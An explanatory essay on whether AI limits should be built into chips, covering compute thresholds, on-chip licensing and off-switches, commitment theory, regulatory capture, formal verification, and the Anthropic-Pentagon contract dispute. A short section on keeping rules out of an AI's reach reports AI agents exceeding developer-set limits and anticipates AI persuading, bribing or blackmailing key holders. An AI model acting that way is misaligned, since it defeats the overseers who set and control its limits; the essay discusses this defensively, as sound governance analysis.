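# Hardware-enforced AI governance: should limits on AI be built into chips or left to institutions?

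## What it means to put a rule in hardware

AI governance is the set of laws, agency orders, contracts, company policies and norms that steer how people develop and use artificial intelligence. One branch, compute governance, regulates computing power by setting rules on who may buy the specialised chips that train and run large AI models, how much computation they may use, and what they must report. These laws and policies form an administrative layer, which works only as long as officials, managers and courts keep applying it.

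Since about 2024, some researchers have proposed moving some limits on AI from institutions into chips. A hardware-enforced rule is one that a device applies by itself, by not carrying out operations the rule forbids. These researchers hope that such a limit would hold even if a government, regulator or company gave way. How reasonable that hope is depends on what exactly is built into the hardware, and the proposals differ on this more than their shared vocabulary suggests.

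### One rule in four places

Suppose a rule forbids training runs above a set amount of computation without approval. In a training run, which often lasts weeks, a model acquires its abilities by processing data. Developers measure the size of a run in operations, or single steps of arithmetic. In 2023 the US government required developers to report runs above 10²⁶ operations. The H100, a widely used AI chip from the US firm Nvidia, can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ simple operations a second, according to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025). At that speed, 20,000 H100s would take about 29 days to reach the threshold. Real runs take longer because chips spend time waiting for data and often use slower, more precise arithmetic.

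A legislature could write the rule into a statute. The nearest examples are milder, since neither made developers wait for permission. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and its developer must then assess and reduce risks and report serious incidents. In the US, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ operations. Officials who apply such rules depend on what developers tell them. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found no independent technical check on reported computation in the EU, the US or the UK. A developer could break the statute by training the model anyway and misreporting the total, at the risk of a later penalty. How a rule can be changed depends on its legal form. The EU can update its threshold under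 a procedure in the Act. A president could revoke the American order alone, and a new president did so in January 2025.

The same sentence could appear in a developer's own safety policy, with a board or an internal committee giving the approval. Employees would apply the rule, and breaking or changing it would take a decision by management. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, see a reason for outside oversight here, since companies racing to release products before their rivals may skimp on assessing the risks.

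The limit could also be enforced in software. Many developers rent their chips from cloud providers, and a provider's programs could add up each customer's chip-hours and stop scheduling work at the limit. Providers already have much of the data they would need, because they record chip-hours, power draw and network traffic for billing. Ansari cites classifiers that distinguished AI training from other work with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but those customers were cooperative, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers on customers who disguise what they run. A program would apply the rule without anyone having to remember to. But the provider's administrators could edit the program or switch it off, and a customer could split a run among several providers or move it to its own machines.

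In the fourth version, the chip, or a small processor sealed in with it, keeps the count and stops work at the limit unless it receives an approval with the right cryptographic signature. A large run spreads over thousands of chips, and getting them to pool their counts is one of the harder design problems. The owner houses the machine and controls all the ordinary software, but cannot lift the limit by giving orders to staff. Breaking the rule now takes a physical attack on the device, a flaw in its design, a supply of chips without the mechanism, or theft of the signing key, the secret number that produces valid signatures. The requirements for changing the rule are less clear, because "in the chip" can mean several things.

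### Why chips attract the rules

Sastry and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, attribute the interest in chips to properties that data, algorithms and trained models lack. Large clusters are hard to hide. A system of 20,000 H100s that Amazon announced would draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding networking, storage and cooling, and a building to house such a system can cost up to several billion dollars. Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, whereas nobody can recall a published algorithm. Regulators can also quantify chips by their speed.

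Very few firms make high-end AI chips for data centres. By O'Gara and colleagues' figures, these were fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2023. Nvidia dominates their design, the Taiwanese firm TSMC dominates their fabrication, and the Dutch firm ASML supplies crucial manufacturing machines. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts TSMC's share of the world's most advanced chips at over 90% in 2023. A mechanism built in by a handful of companies could reach a large part of frontier AI without affecting phones, cars or household computers.

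These advantages may not last. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, points out that once somebody has demonstrated an AI capability, the cost of reproducing it tends to fall as hardware and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads. A limit on computation is therefore better at catching the first developer to reach a dangerous capability than later ones. Ansari also raises a problem of timing. Estimates suggest that the more ambitious chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take four more years for enough of the new chips to be in use. By then, chip manufacture may be less concentrated.

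### Where the proposals came from

Export controls first drove interest in the idea. In October 2023 the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on selling AI chips to China. At the same time, it asked for hardware that could limit the training of large models and suggested that chips with such features might be exempt, according to *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank. Two reports followed in January 2024. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* introduced the phrase "on-chip governance mechanisms" and argued that much of the technology was already on the market, citing chips that block unauthorised applications on iPhones and chips that Google uses to check remotely that machines in its data centres are sound. The other report, by Kulp and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute,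 proposed licences that a chip would use up as it worked.

A more ambitious line began with David Dalrymple of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British public funder of research. In August 2024, a *Memo* (2024) set out the "flexible hardware-enabled guarantee", or flexHEG, in which a second processor, sealed in with the AI chip, checks the chip's work against rules that several governments have agreed. It argued that penalties after the fact may be worthless if the violation is itself a catastrophe. In Dalrymple's original version, the device would judge compliance by itself and report to nobody, and built-in restrictions on future rules would stop governments from using it for surveillance. *Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) developed the proposal that same month. By April 2025, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues,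 2025), which Dalrymple also co-wrote, had concluded that key parts of the original design were probably out of reach for early devices, and had widened the term to include devices that only prove things about their own use.

The *Memo* projected compelling prototypes by the end of 2025, given a concerted effort, but in April 2026 Ansari still classed on-chip counting of operations among the ideas without a working prototype. Meanwhile, the US Congress took up a looser version, the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025. It would require "chip security mechanisms" for exported AI chips. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post on the text that a House committee passed in March 2026, notes that software or periodic on-site audits would count as such mechanisms. If the Commerce Department required only audits, exporters could comply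 without altering their chips.

### Three meanings of "hardware-enforced"

Even among designs that do alter the chip, the phrase covers quite different arrangements.

In the strictest sense, the rule is part of the circuit. The factory etches a maximum into the silicon or burns it into write-once memory, and no later message can change it. One such component is the antifuse, a tiny link that starts open and that a high voltage closes permanently. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests scattering thousands or millions of antifuses through a chip to disable it after tampering. A limit fixed this way would hold whatever the maker, the owner or any government later wanted, but it could not be updated as AI developed. Sastry and colleagues report that the computation used to train notable models had been doubling about every six months. At that pace, a limit equal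 to the largest training run on the day of manufacture would, four years later, allow 1/256 of the largest run.

A changeable ruleset is instead part of the firmware, the low-level software stored in the device, and the device accepts new firmware only with a valid signature. Petrie and colleagues leave open who would sign. It could be anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states, meaning a required number of them acting together. Updates could be compulsory, say every three months, and the chip would stop working if its owner failed to install one. The hardware ensures that the chip follows whatever rule the key holders have signed. If they raise the threshold tenfold, or replace it with a ban on some type of model, every chip will apply the new rule as firmly as the old one. The *Memo* called for a device with no viable bypass and also "maximum flexibility for the decision-makers"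 without new hardware. A chip could meet both demands and still offer no protection against the decision-makers.

An expiring licence puts still less of the rule into the chip. The licence is a signed permission to operate for a certain time or amount of work, and without it the chip stops or slows down. In the version that O'Gara and colleagues describe, the chip meters its own work and stores the licence provider's public key, a number that can check signatures but not produce them, in memory that nobody can modify. Intel already sells some processor features under a similar scheme. As Petrie and colleagues observe, an owner who controls what reaches the chip could block an order to shut down, but blocking messages does not renew an expired licence. The chip checks only that the licence is genuine and still valid, so some office has to decide whether a training run deserves one. This is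 also true of the design in Petrie (2025), *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, which spreads the check over thousands of separate blocks in the silicon.

Only fixed logic puts the rule entirely in the hardware. In the other two arrangements, the hardware ensures that the chip follows instructions authorised by a key, and people hold that key. One machine can combine these arrangements. In the scheme of *Resourced Authority* (2026), each licence grants a computing budget β, and the chip enforces a ceiling Γ that β cannot exceed, whoever signs the licence. Below the ceiling, the paper locates governing authority in the signing key. However, Γ can be changed by reprogramming the layer that enforces it.

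### What a chip could guarantee

Petrie and colleagues classify the mechanisms differently, by what they guarantee and to whom. In verification, a chip's user proves to someone else how the chip was used. For example, several groups of chips might each produce an attestation, a signed statement of how many operations they had contributed to a model. Their guarantee processors (the second processors in the flexHEG design) could then add up the figures and reveal only that the total was below 10²⁶. The user can still exceed the limit or refuse to prove anything, so verification works only if others are prepared to respond. Location checks are also a form of verification. A server in a known place sends the chip a signal, and the delay before the reply arrives puts an upper bound on the distance between them. *Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, assesses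 these checks as an aid to export controls.

In the narrower sense used here, a rule makes the chips block the forbidden work itself, such as any operation that would take the run past a total of 10²⁶. In a binding commitment, owners impose a rule on their own chips for a fixed period, cannot lift it early, and can prove to others that it is in place. Two rival developers might each lock their chips at 10²⁶ operations for six months on condition that the other did the same. If both had also agreed to renew well before the end, a missed renewal would warn the other side before the lock expired.

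Under discretionary enforcement, an authority decides case by case. It might license a very large training run for a developer that has passed an audit, then refuse the next licence if that developer breaks a regulation. The authority can therefore respond to conduct that no chip can observe, but it can also single out one company or country, which is much harder under a uniform ruleset. Petrie and colleagues would limit this power with a baseline ruleset, a minimum of computing, such as work on small clusters, that a developer may still do after losing its licence.

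The example from the beginning combines a rule with discretion. "No run above 10²⁶ operations" is the rule, while "without approval" gives discretion to an office that somebody might want to influence.

### Capture, pressure and override

Capture means that an interested party gains lasting influence over the people who write or apply a rule, so that the rule serves that party. For example, the approval office might recruit most of its experts from the three largest AI developers, and over the years its conditions might come to match what those three already do and what no newcomer can afford. The office would then be captured even though nobody had threatened it and it still applied the rule to the letter. Sastry and colleagues list regulatory capture among the objections that critics raised to licensing large amounts of computation.

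Pressure means using threats or inducements to make the keeper of a rule give way, without controlling that keeper. Suppose a chip company holds the signing key, and a government tells it to license one training run or lose its largest export market. The company signs. This is not capture, because the company's managers resent the demand and still apply the usual conditions to everyone else. Nobody has set the rule aside either, because the company approved the run.

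Override means that someone with the authority or the means sets the rule aside, lawfully or not. The new American president lawfully overrode the reporting order by cancelling it, without having to control or threaten the officials who collected the reports. A chip owner who cuts open the enclosure and disables the counter also overrides the rule, but without the authority to do so.

A single episode can involve more than one of these, as when a captured legislature repeals the rule. Some are easier for an outsider to notice than others. A repeal is public, and a broken enclosure may leave marks, but a captured office keeps issuing approvals in the proper form.

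## The argument for hardware, premise by premise

Engineers who write about hardware-enforced rules mostly discuss tamper sensors and cryptography, while policy analysts discuss treaties and who should hold the keys. Their points belong to a single argument, which in its strongest form has five premises:

1. The institutions that keep rules on AI can be captured, pressured or overridden.
2. A chip can apply a rule against its owner's will.
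3. The rules that matter can be stated in a form that a chip can check.
4. Whoever can change the rule in the chip is harder to move than the institution that the chip replaces.
5. A rule that is hard to change is worth its rigidity.

If all five premises hold, some limits on AI should be built into chips and not depend on institutions alone. The premises are matters of degree, so the argument requires only that a rule would fail less often when enforced by a chip than by a regulator, and that this benefit would outweigh the drawbacks. That could be true even if regulators are somewhat effective and chips can be broken.

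If institutions kept their rules reliably, hardware would add expense without adding protection. If owners can defeat the chip, the rule binds only those who would have obeyed a statute anyway, and officials may relax their other checks because they believe it binds everyone. If a chip cannot check the rule that matters, it will enforce a substitute, such as a limit on the number of operations, and developers can do dangerous things while staying under it. If the key holders are as easy to influence as the old regulator, lobbyists and foreign governments will pressure them instead. And if the harm from rigidity outweighs its benefits, a chip could work as designed and still make things worse by enforcing a limit that everyone has come to regard as a mistake.

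The premises are also in tension, because the key holders, whether a company or a quorum of governments, are institutions too. Someone who believes that every institution eventually gives way has no reason to trust them. The argument therefore needs the narrower claim that some institutions give way and that particular features, such as requiring more signatures, help others hold out longer. But those features also slow the correction of mistakes, so making the key holders harder to sway tends to increase the harm from rigidity.

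### Gaining by giving up a choice

The idea that people can gain by giving up a choice is much older than AI chips. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, imagined a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay only $16,000. Announcing this limit achieves little, because the seller knows that the buyer would pay more if pressed. So the buyer makes an enforceable $5,000 bet with a third person that the price will not go above $16,000. Paying $17,000 would now cost the buyer $22,000 in all, more than the house is worth to them. A seller who knows about the bet must accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

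By the same logic, being unable to comply can protect people from threats. Schelling's examples include time locks on bank vaults, the compulsory secret ballot, and trucks with signs warning that the driver does not control the alarm and lock. A robber gains nothing by threatening a bank manager who cannot open the vault before morning. Likewise, a government gains nothing by threatening to close its market to a chip company if the company cannot lift the limit. This is probably the best theoretical support for hardware as a defence against pressure, but it requires that the person making the threat know about the lock beforehand. A secret lock may stop the company from complying, but it does not prevent the threat or the damage if it is carried out.

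Schelling also saw that such a commitment can fail, because the seller could find the third person and offer a modest sum to cancel the bet. Most contractual commitments, he wrote, only "shift the locus and personnel of the negotiation", in the hope that the new person will be harder to reach or have less reason to concede. The holder of a signing key is in the same position as the third person. Schelling suggested two remedies. The buyer could bet with many people, so that bringing them all into the negotiation would cost too much, and a quorum of key holders works on this principle. Or the buyer could bet with an institution whose success depends on a reputation for never renegotiating. The comparison with a vault is weaker on timing, because a time lock opens in the morning without anyone judging whether it should, whereas a limit on AI might have to last for years while the technology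 changes.

Schelling's buyer is trying to beat an opponent, whereas the political theorist Jon Elster, in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), studied people who bind themselves against their own later wishes. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens without steering towards them, so he has his crew tie him to the mast, plug their ears and ignore his orders to release him. A government might likewise accept locked chips because it expects to be tempted to exceed their limits once a rival pulls ahead. But Ulysses bound only himself, and his crew could tell when the ship had passed the island and they could safely untie him. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster drew back from treating constitutions as self-binding, since the people who write them often bind their opponents or successors. If a few governments agreed on a rule and had it built into chips sold everywhere, most of those it bound would not have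 consented to it.

People can break a promise without any weakness of will. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that even well-meaning, well-informed policymakers will break promises if they choose the best action at each moment. Suppose a government does not want houses on a flood plain and says it will not build dams to protect them. Once the houses are built, protecting them is the better choice. People foresee this, so they build, and the government pays for the dams. In the paper's two-period model, the public's first decision, x₁, depends partly on the policy it expects later, π₂. A policymaker who chooses π₂ in the second period takes x₁ as given, and so ignores how the public's expectation of π₂ affected it.

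A regulator of large training runs could face the same problem. In an invented example, the outcome is worth 0 to the country if nobody builds a data centre for forbidden runs, −10 if a developer builds one and it stands idle, and −4 if the developer builds one and the regulator then approves the run. Once the data centre exists, approval is the better choice, at −4 rather than −10. A developer who expects this will build, and the country ends up at −4. If the regulator were unable to approve the run, the developer would not build and the country would stay at 0.

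Kydland and Prescott therefore favoured simple rules, so that departures would be obvious, and institutions that make rules slow to change "in all but emergency situations". They suggested, among other things, that new rules on taxes and money take effect only after a two-year delay. Such a delay requires only a statute, so their theory supports commitment in general more than it supports chips. The emergency exception also gives power to whoever is allowed to declare an emergency, and a chip that accepted emergency updates would have the same weakness.

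North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, applied similar reasoning to rulers. People invest less if they expect the ruler to take the proceeds, so a rule protecting them encourages more investment when the ruler can't easily revise it. A strong government can therefore gain by limiting itself. The same applies to chips with remote off-switches. A foreign customer who fears that the seller's government will use the switch as a bargaining tool will buy fewer chips, so a credible limit on that government could increase sales. The limits that North and Weingast studied, however, were institutional. They credit the arrangements that followed England's Glorious Revolution of 1688, which gave Parliament more power over the Crown, with making the government's promises about property credible. Members of Parliament had their own reasons to defend that settlement. The English case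 shows that institutions can sometimes make a limit hold without hardware. A fair test of chips would compare them both with a weak regulator and with an institution as well designed as England's.

### Rules built into things

The political theorist Langdon Winner argued in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980) that a physical arrangement can go on sorting people long after its designer has left office, without any official making another decision. He described low bridges over the parkways of Long Island, near New York. By his account, the planner Robert Moses had them built low to keep out buses, and with them poor and Black visitors who had no cars. Later scholars have disputed both the motive and the effect, but Winner's general point does not depend on the example. Advocates of hardware limits want chips to work in the same way. This is also a reason for caution, because people whom a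 bridge or a chip turns away may not realise that anybody made a rule. The comparison fits only limits etched into the circuit, because a signed update can change the others.

The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, in *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999), distinguished four things that regulate behaviour: law, social norms, markets and architecture, which on the internet means software code. A law against opening someone else's files threatens a penalty afterwards, while a password system stops the intruder at the time, even one who doesn't know the law. Lessig added that governments can regulate indirectly by telling companies how to write their code, and may escape blame because users see only a product that does not do what they want. A government could hide an unpopular limit in a chip in the same way. Lessig saw open-source software as one check on this power, since users can inspect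 it and remove what they object to. The owner of a sealed chip cannot remove the rule, even if the design is public. Enforcement through architecture therefore has a greater benefit in chips than in most software, but Lessig's worry about it also applies more strongly.

### Preventing a breach or punishing it

Most law works by punishing breaches. In the usual economic account, a penalty deters someone only if p × F is greater than g, where p is the chance that the offender will have to pay, F is the size of the penalty and g is the gain from breaking the rule. If a developer expects to gain $2 billion from a forbidden training run and puts the chance of being fined at 25%, the fine has to exceed $8 billion to deter it.

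This calculation fails for some of the actors who matter most. A company cannot pay more than it owns, so a start-up worth $1 billion has no reason to fear an $8 billion fine more than a $1 billion one. The penalty may not matter at all to a terrorist group, or to executives who think the finished system will make their company too powerful to punish. For a large state, p may be close to zero because no court can compel it to pay. The flexHEG *Memo* argued that a catastrophe would make any later penalty pointless. It also argued that developers who would rather obey have to be confident that no rival can break the rule alone. Otherwise, their main concern will still be who can release a more powerful system sooner.

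Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, proposed hardware on which people would comply "not by fear of sanctions from a court" but because a breach would be physically impossible. Their scheme still depends on the law, which would have to require every provider of sufficiently powerful hardware to make sure that it ran only code with a proof of compliance. In a later talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark suggested banning artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most mental tasks, unless its makers could put numerical bounds on its risks. He compared this to the ban on selling drugs without such evidence.

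Someone would still have to punish a manufacturer that left the mechanism out. That should be easier than punishing the many people who use chips, because chip makers are few and have assets, known addresses and customers to lose. The mechanism would be much less effective against a state that can make its own chips.

### Keeping the rule out of the AI's reach

A separate argument for hardware concerns cases where the rule-breaker is an AI system itself rather than a person, a company or a state. Malware that gains enough control of an operating system can disable the antivirus program running on it. Engineers responded by moving sensitive functions, such as storing keys and checking the software that starts a computer, into separate chips or isolated parts of a processor. By analogy, a program that limits an AI system should not run where that system could edit it. METR, an organisation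 that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that AI agents had already gone beyond the limits their developer set for them.

*Governing Intelligence at the Hardware Layer*, a self-published thesis by Grassby (2026), makes the boldest version of the argument. Grassby claims that software cannot alter a rule in physically isolated hardware, however well it reasons, and that the protection therefore does not weaken as AI improves. Grassby also licenses the design. The thesis describes a royalty on each device, and AIEP's *Patents*, a page from the same programme, lists 19 patent applications, all pending. The chip does not exist yet, and it would have to read an AI system's goals directly from the hardware, which nobody has shown how to do.

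The point about isolation is sound, but it supports less than Grassby claims. It is a reason to keep the limit separate from the AI, and a special chip is only one way to do that. A cloud provider could put the limit on another computer, run by separate administrators, with no connection through which the AI could change it. This would protect the limit from the AI but not from the provider. A limit sealed into the chip has an advantage when the chip's owner cannot be trusted either.

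Isolation also does not stop an AI from manipulating people outside the machine. Tegmark and Omohundro expect advanced AI to use persuasion, bribery or blackmail, and they warn that giving small groups too much power makes those groups targets. An AI that cannot alter a chip might still persuade a key holder to sign an update. Grassby answers that a network of devices would identify and reject any tampered chip, but that does not help when the update carries a valid signature. Grassby also concedes that hardware can enforce a rule but cannot determine whether the rule is adequate.

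### Chips that demand a proof

Tegmark and Omohundro went beyond isolation. They proposed hardware that would run a program only if it came with a valid mathematical proof that the program met a formal specification, a requirement written precisely enough for a computer to check. People, with help from AI, would write the specification, and an AI system would write the program and the proof. A checker that the AI had no part in writing would then examine the proof. Nobody would need to trust the AI, because a false proof would fail the check however clever the AI was.

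The scheme relies on proofs being much easier to check than to find. One checker, for a system called Metamath, is about 300 lines of code. Finding a proof means searching through strings of symbols, and the number of possible strings grows exponentially with their length. Tegmark and Omohundro hoped that AI would cut the search by splitting a proof into parts. If a proof of length 2n requires a search through 2²ⁿ strings, two proofs of length n require a search through only 2ⁿ + 2ⁿ. For n = 20, that reduces about 1.1 trillion possibilities to about 2.1 million.

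Several of Tegmark and Omohundro's examples are close to the chip rules that governance researchers discuss. In one, which works like an expiring licence, a regulator steadily issues cryptographic tokens to approved projects. Another is a processor that does not work outside a permitted area. They also proposed "meta-contracts", rules in secure hardware about how other rules may change, such as a voting procedure. Meta-contracts bear directly on who can influence the key holders, but a voting procedure does not prevent the voters from being captured. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves wrote that no amount of technical work will suffice if the first company to build superintelligence captures its national government.

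*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, an essay from August 2024, is the fullest published reply. It starts from the fact that proofs apply to symbols, while chips are physical objects. Engineers used formal verification, which means proving that a program meets its specification, on software for the spacecraft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. They could rule out certain errors in the code but not a faulty transistor, and they proved nothing about the landing as a whole. The essay cites an analysis that attributed roughly 20% of the failure risk in Mars missions to software, so perfect code would still leave about 80% of the risk.

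A related objection applies more directly to chips. Even if a proof is correct, a buyer or inspector cannot easily tell whether a machine matches it, because the machine might contain a manufacturing defect or a hidden circuit. Tegmark and Omohundro mention one such attack, in which a tiny added capacitor slowly charges and then opens a way into the chip. They called for protected manufacturing and for proofs that sensors would detect every physically possible attack, but listed both as unsolved research problems. The essay concludes that any guarantee about a physical system would need intensive, continuous inspection. Inspectors work for institutions, so the scheme would again depend on people who can be pressured or deceived.

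The essay also argues that the worst harms are too complex to model. To prove that a DNA sequence is harmless, it suggests, one might have to simulate a virus in a human body for years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered only 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. A commenter replied that the essay attacks a much broader claim than the original proposals made, and that those proposals included narrower guarantees, such as a DNA synthesiser that cannot make certain listed pathogens. This reply has some force for chips, because checking that a counter has stayed below 10²⁶ doesn't require a model of the human body. But the proof then covers only the narrow rule, and someone still has to show that the rule prevents the harm.

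Current AI models present another difficulty because they are neural networks, whose behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers rather than instructions written by a programmer. Tegmark and Omohundro thought these networks too messy to verify easily, and expected that AI would help turn what they had learned into ordinary code. Until someone can do that, hardware that accepted only programs with proofs of safe behaviour would have to refuse today's leading models. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) accepts that formal verification gives a complete guarantee under stated assumptions, but finds that current methods cannot give strong assurance about how frontier systems behave. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* supports using AI to write verified software, but rejects this as a substitute for other safety work. The speaker also doubts that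 verified tools could compete with generally capable AI.

Safety proofs also have theoretical limits. Tegmark and Omohundro argued that, because computers have a finite number of states, somebody can violate any safety property that has no proof. In principle one could check every state, but even 100 bits of memory have about 1.3 × 10³⁰ of them, so a proof may exist but be far too long to find. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) identifies an obstacle that more computing power would not remove. A verifier works from a fixed set of axioms, and a system can contain too much information for the verifier to prove from those axioms that it is safe. The verifier would therefore be unable to certify some safe systems. A sound verifier would still not certify an unsafe one, so this limit leads to excessive caution.

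Proofs have become easier to find, which supports Tegmark and Omohundro's argument. Writing verified software used to take specialists enormous effort, but AI systems can now produce long proofs that a computer checks. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), AI coding agents will probably make verification practical for many more components, though verification cannot remove every risk. For a hardware-enforced rule, the most promising targets are the small programs that count operations, check signatures and decide whether an update is valid. Proofs about these programs would rule out many of the software flaws that an owner might exploit, but they would not protect the keys. Tegmark and Omohundro say that the code meant to prevent an unauthorised launch of US nuclear missiles was "00000000" for 15 years, a weakness that a proof about the lock would not have fixed.

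## Do institutions give way?

The first premise of the argument for hardware is that people can capture, pressure or override the institutions that maintain rules on AI. This does happen sometimes, but elected governments are supposed to be able to drop their predecessors' policies, so the end of a rule is not always a failure. Even a failure supports the case for chips only if a chip would have prevented it. By these two tests, the recent American record is more mixed than a list of abandoned rules would suggest.

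### How regulators come to serve an industry

The best-known theory of capture comes from the economist George Stigler, who argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually seek out regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit. A government can subsidise an industry, keep newcomers out, hold back substitutes or fix prices, and the industry can give politicians votes and money in return. Small groups have an advantage in this trade. If a rule takes $1 a year from each of 100 million people and gives $10 million a year to each of ten firms, every firm has good reason to hire lobbyists, but almost nobody else has reason to read the rule.

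Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Railways wanted low limits because trucks were taking their short-distance freight, and farmers who owned trucks wanted high ones. The limits tended to be higher in states where farms had more trucks and where rail journeys were too long for trucks to compete. Stigler also pointed out that the federal board regulating airlines had not let in any new major carriers since 1938.

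These findings show that organised interests influence rules, but an industry does not always get its way. Farmers sometimes beat the railways. Congress deregulated air fares and routes in 1978 over the objections of most large airlines, and the airline board, a standard example of capture, closed at the end of 1984.

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss argued in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), which they edited, that scholars had been diagnosing capture too readily. They thought anyone alleging capture should show what the public interest required, that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and that the industry intended this shift and acted to bring it about. A lenient decision is not enough evidence, since a regulator may be short of staff or may honestly agree with the industry. They also distinguished strong capture, where the public would be better off without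 regulation, from weak capture, where the industry's influence reduces the benefits of regulation but does not eliminate them. The usual response to weak capture is to reform the regulator. The book's contributors discuss independent advocates who represent consumers before an agency, and a second office that reviews the agency's decisions.

AI regulators would risk depending on the industry for information, and even for staff. In the same book, the political scientist Nolan McCarty describes how this can happen when a subject is complex.

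Chips would help with only part of this problem. They might protect a rule from later influence, but if the industry influences officials while they write the rule, the chips will enforce the industry's version.

### Anthropic's two limits and the Pentagon

The clearest recent example of pressure involves rules set by a company rather than a regulator. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's AI model Claude since 2024. Both sides in the court case accept most of the facts in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in the US District Court for the Northern District of California. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its commercial ones and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations, but they had always prohibited mass surveillance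 of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These two limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the military used Claude.

In autumn 2025, during talks on a wider deployment, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two limits. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services. On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, or the Pentagon might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Lin later remarked that the first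 threat treated the company as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. Some agencies cut off access the same day. The formal designation followed on 3 March.

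Within hours of the break, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI said that the contract allowed all lawful purposes but barred the military from using its models to direct autonomous weapons where law or policy required human control. OpenAI would also run the models in the cloud, with its own safety software and security-cleared staff. After criticism, it added an explicit clause against domestic surveillance of Americans. In a leaked staff memo, Amodei dismissed these safeguards as "safety theater". The weapons clause stops applying if law and policy no longer require human control, whereas Anthropic's limit did not depend on either.

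The Pentagon's main argument was that no supplier should hold a veto over military operations. The argument is strong because voters can remove a president and Congress can restrict surveillance or weapons by law, but the public cannot vote out a company's managers. If each supplier could attach conditions to lawful operations, military policy would depend partly on the ethics of whichever company made the best model. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argued that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that a supplier of critical systems creates uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful military uses. The Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, said that Anthropic had expected the military to call it in real time for permission to make an exception.

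Anthropic accepted that the government, not private companies, makes military decisions. But it said Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. It also argued that lawmakers had not foreseen the surveillance AI makes possible, so a promise to stay within the law would permit too much. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. On this view, Anthropic was declining to sell a product for uses it considered unsafe, and the government remained free to buy elsewhere.

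The Pentagon had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In California, Lin suspended the measures on 26 March. The administration removed the labels and allowed government employees and contractors to keep using Claude, according to WTOP's *Appeals court rebuffs Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle* (2026). The federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation. According to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a limited financial loss to one company against the danger of courts managing the military's suppliers during an armed conflict.

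The final rulings also conflicted. On 27 August Lin decided most of the California case for Anthropic. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The statute concerned adversaries who might sabotage a system, and the evidence against Anthropic was essentially a four-page memo. The day after the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei that a deal was "very close". But Lin stressed that the Pentagon could choose any supplier it liked.

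On 25 September the appeals court upheld the designation under the other statute by two votes to one. The majority took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not count "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

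Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, reports that by September the Pentagon had already moved about 90% of its classified AI work to other suppliers.

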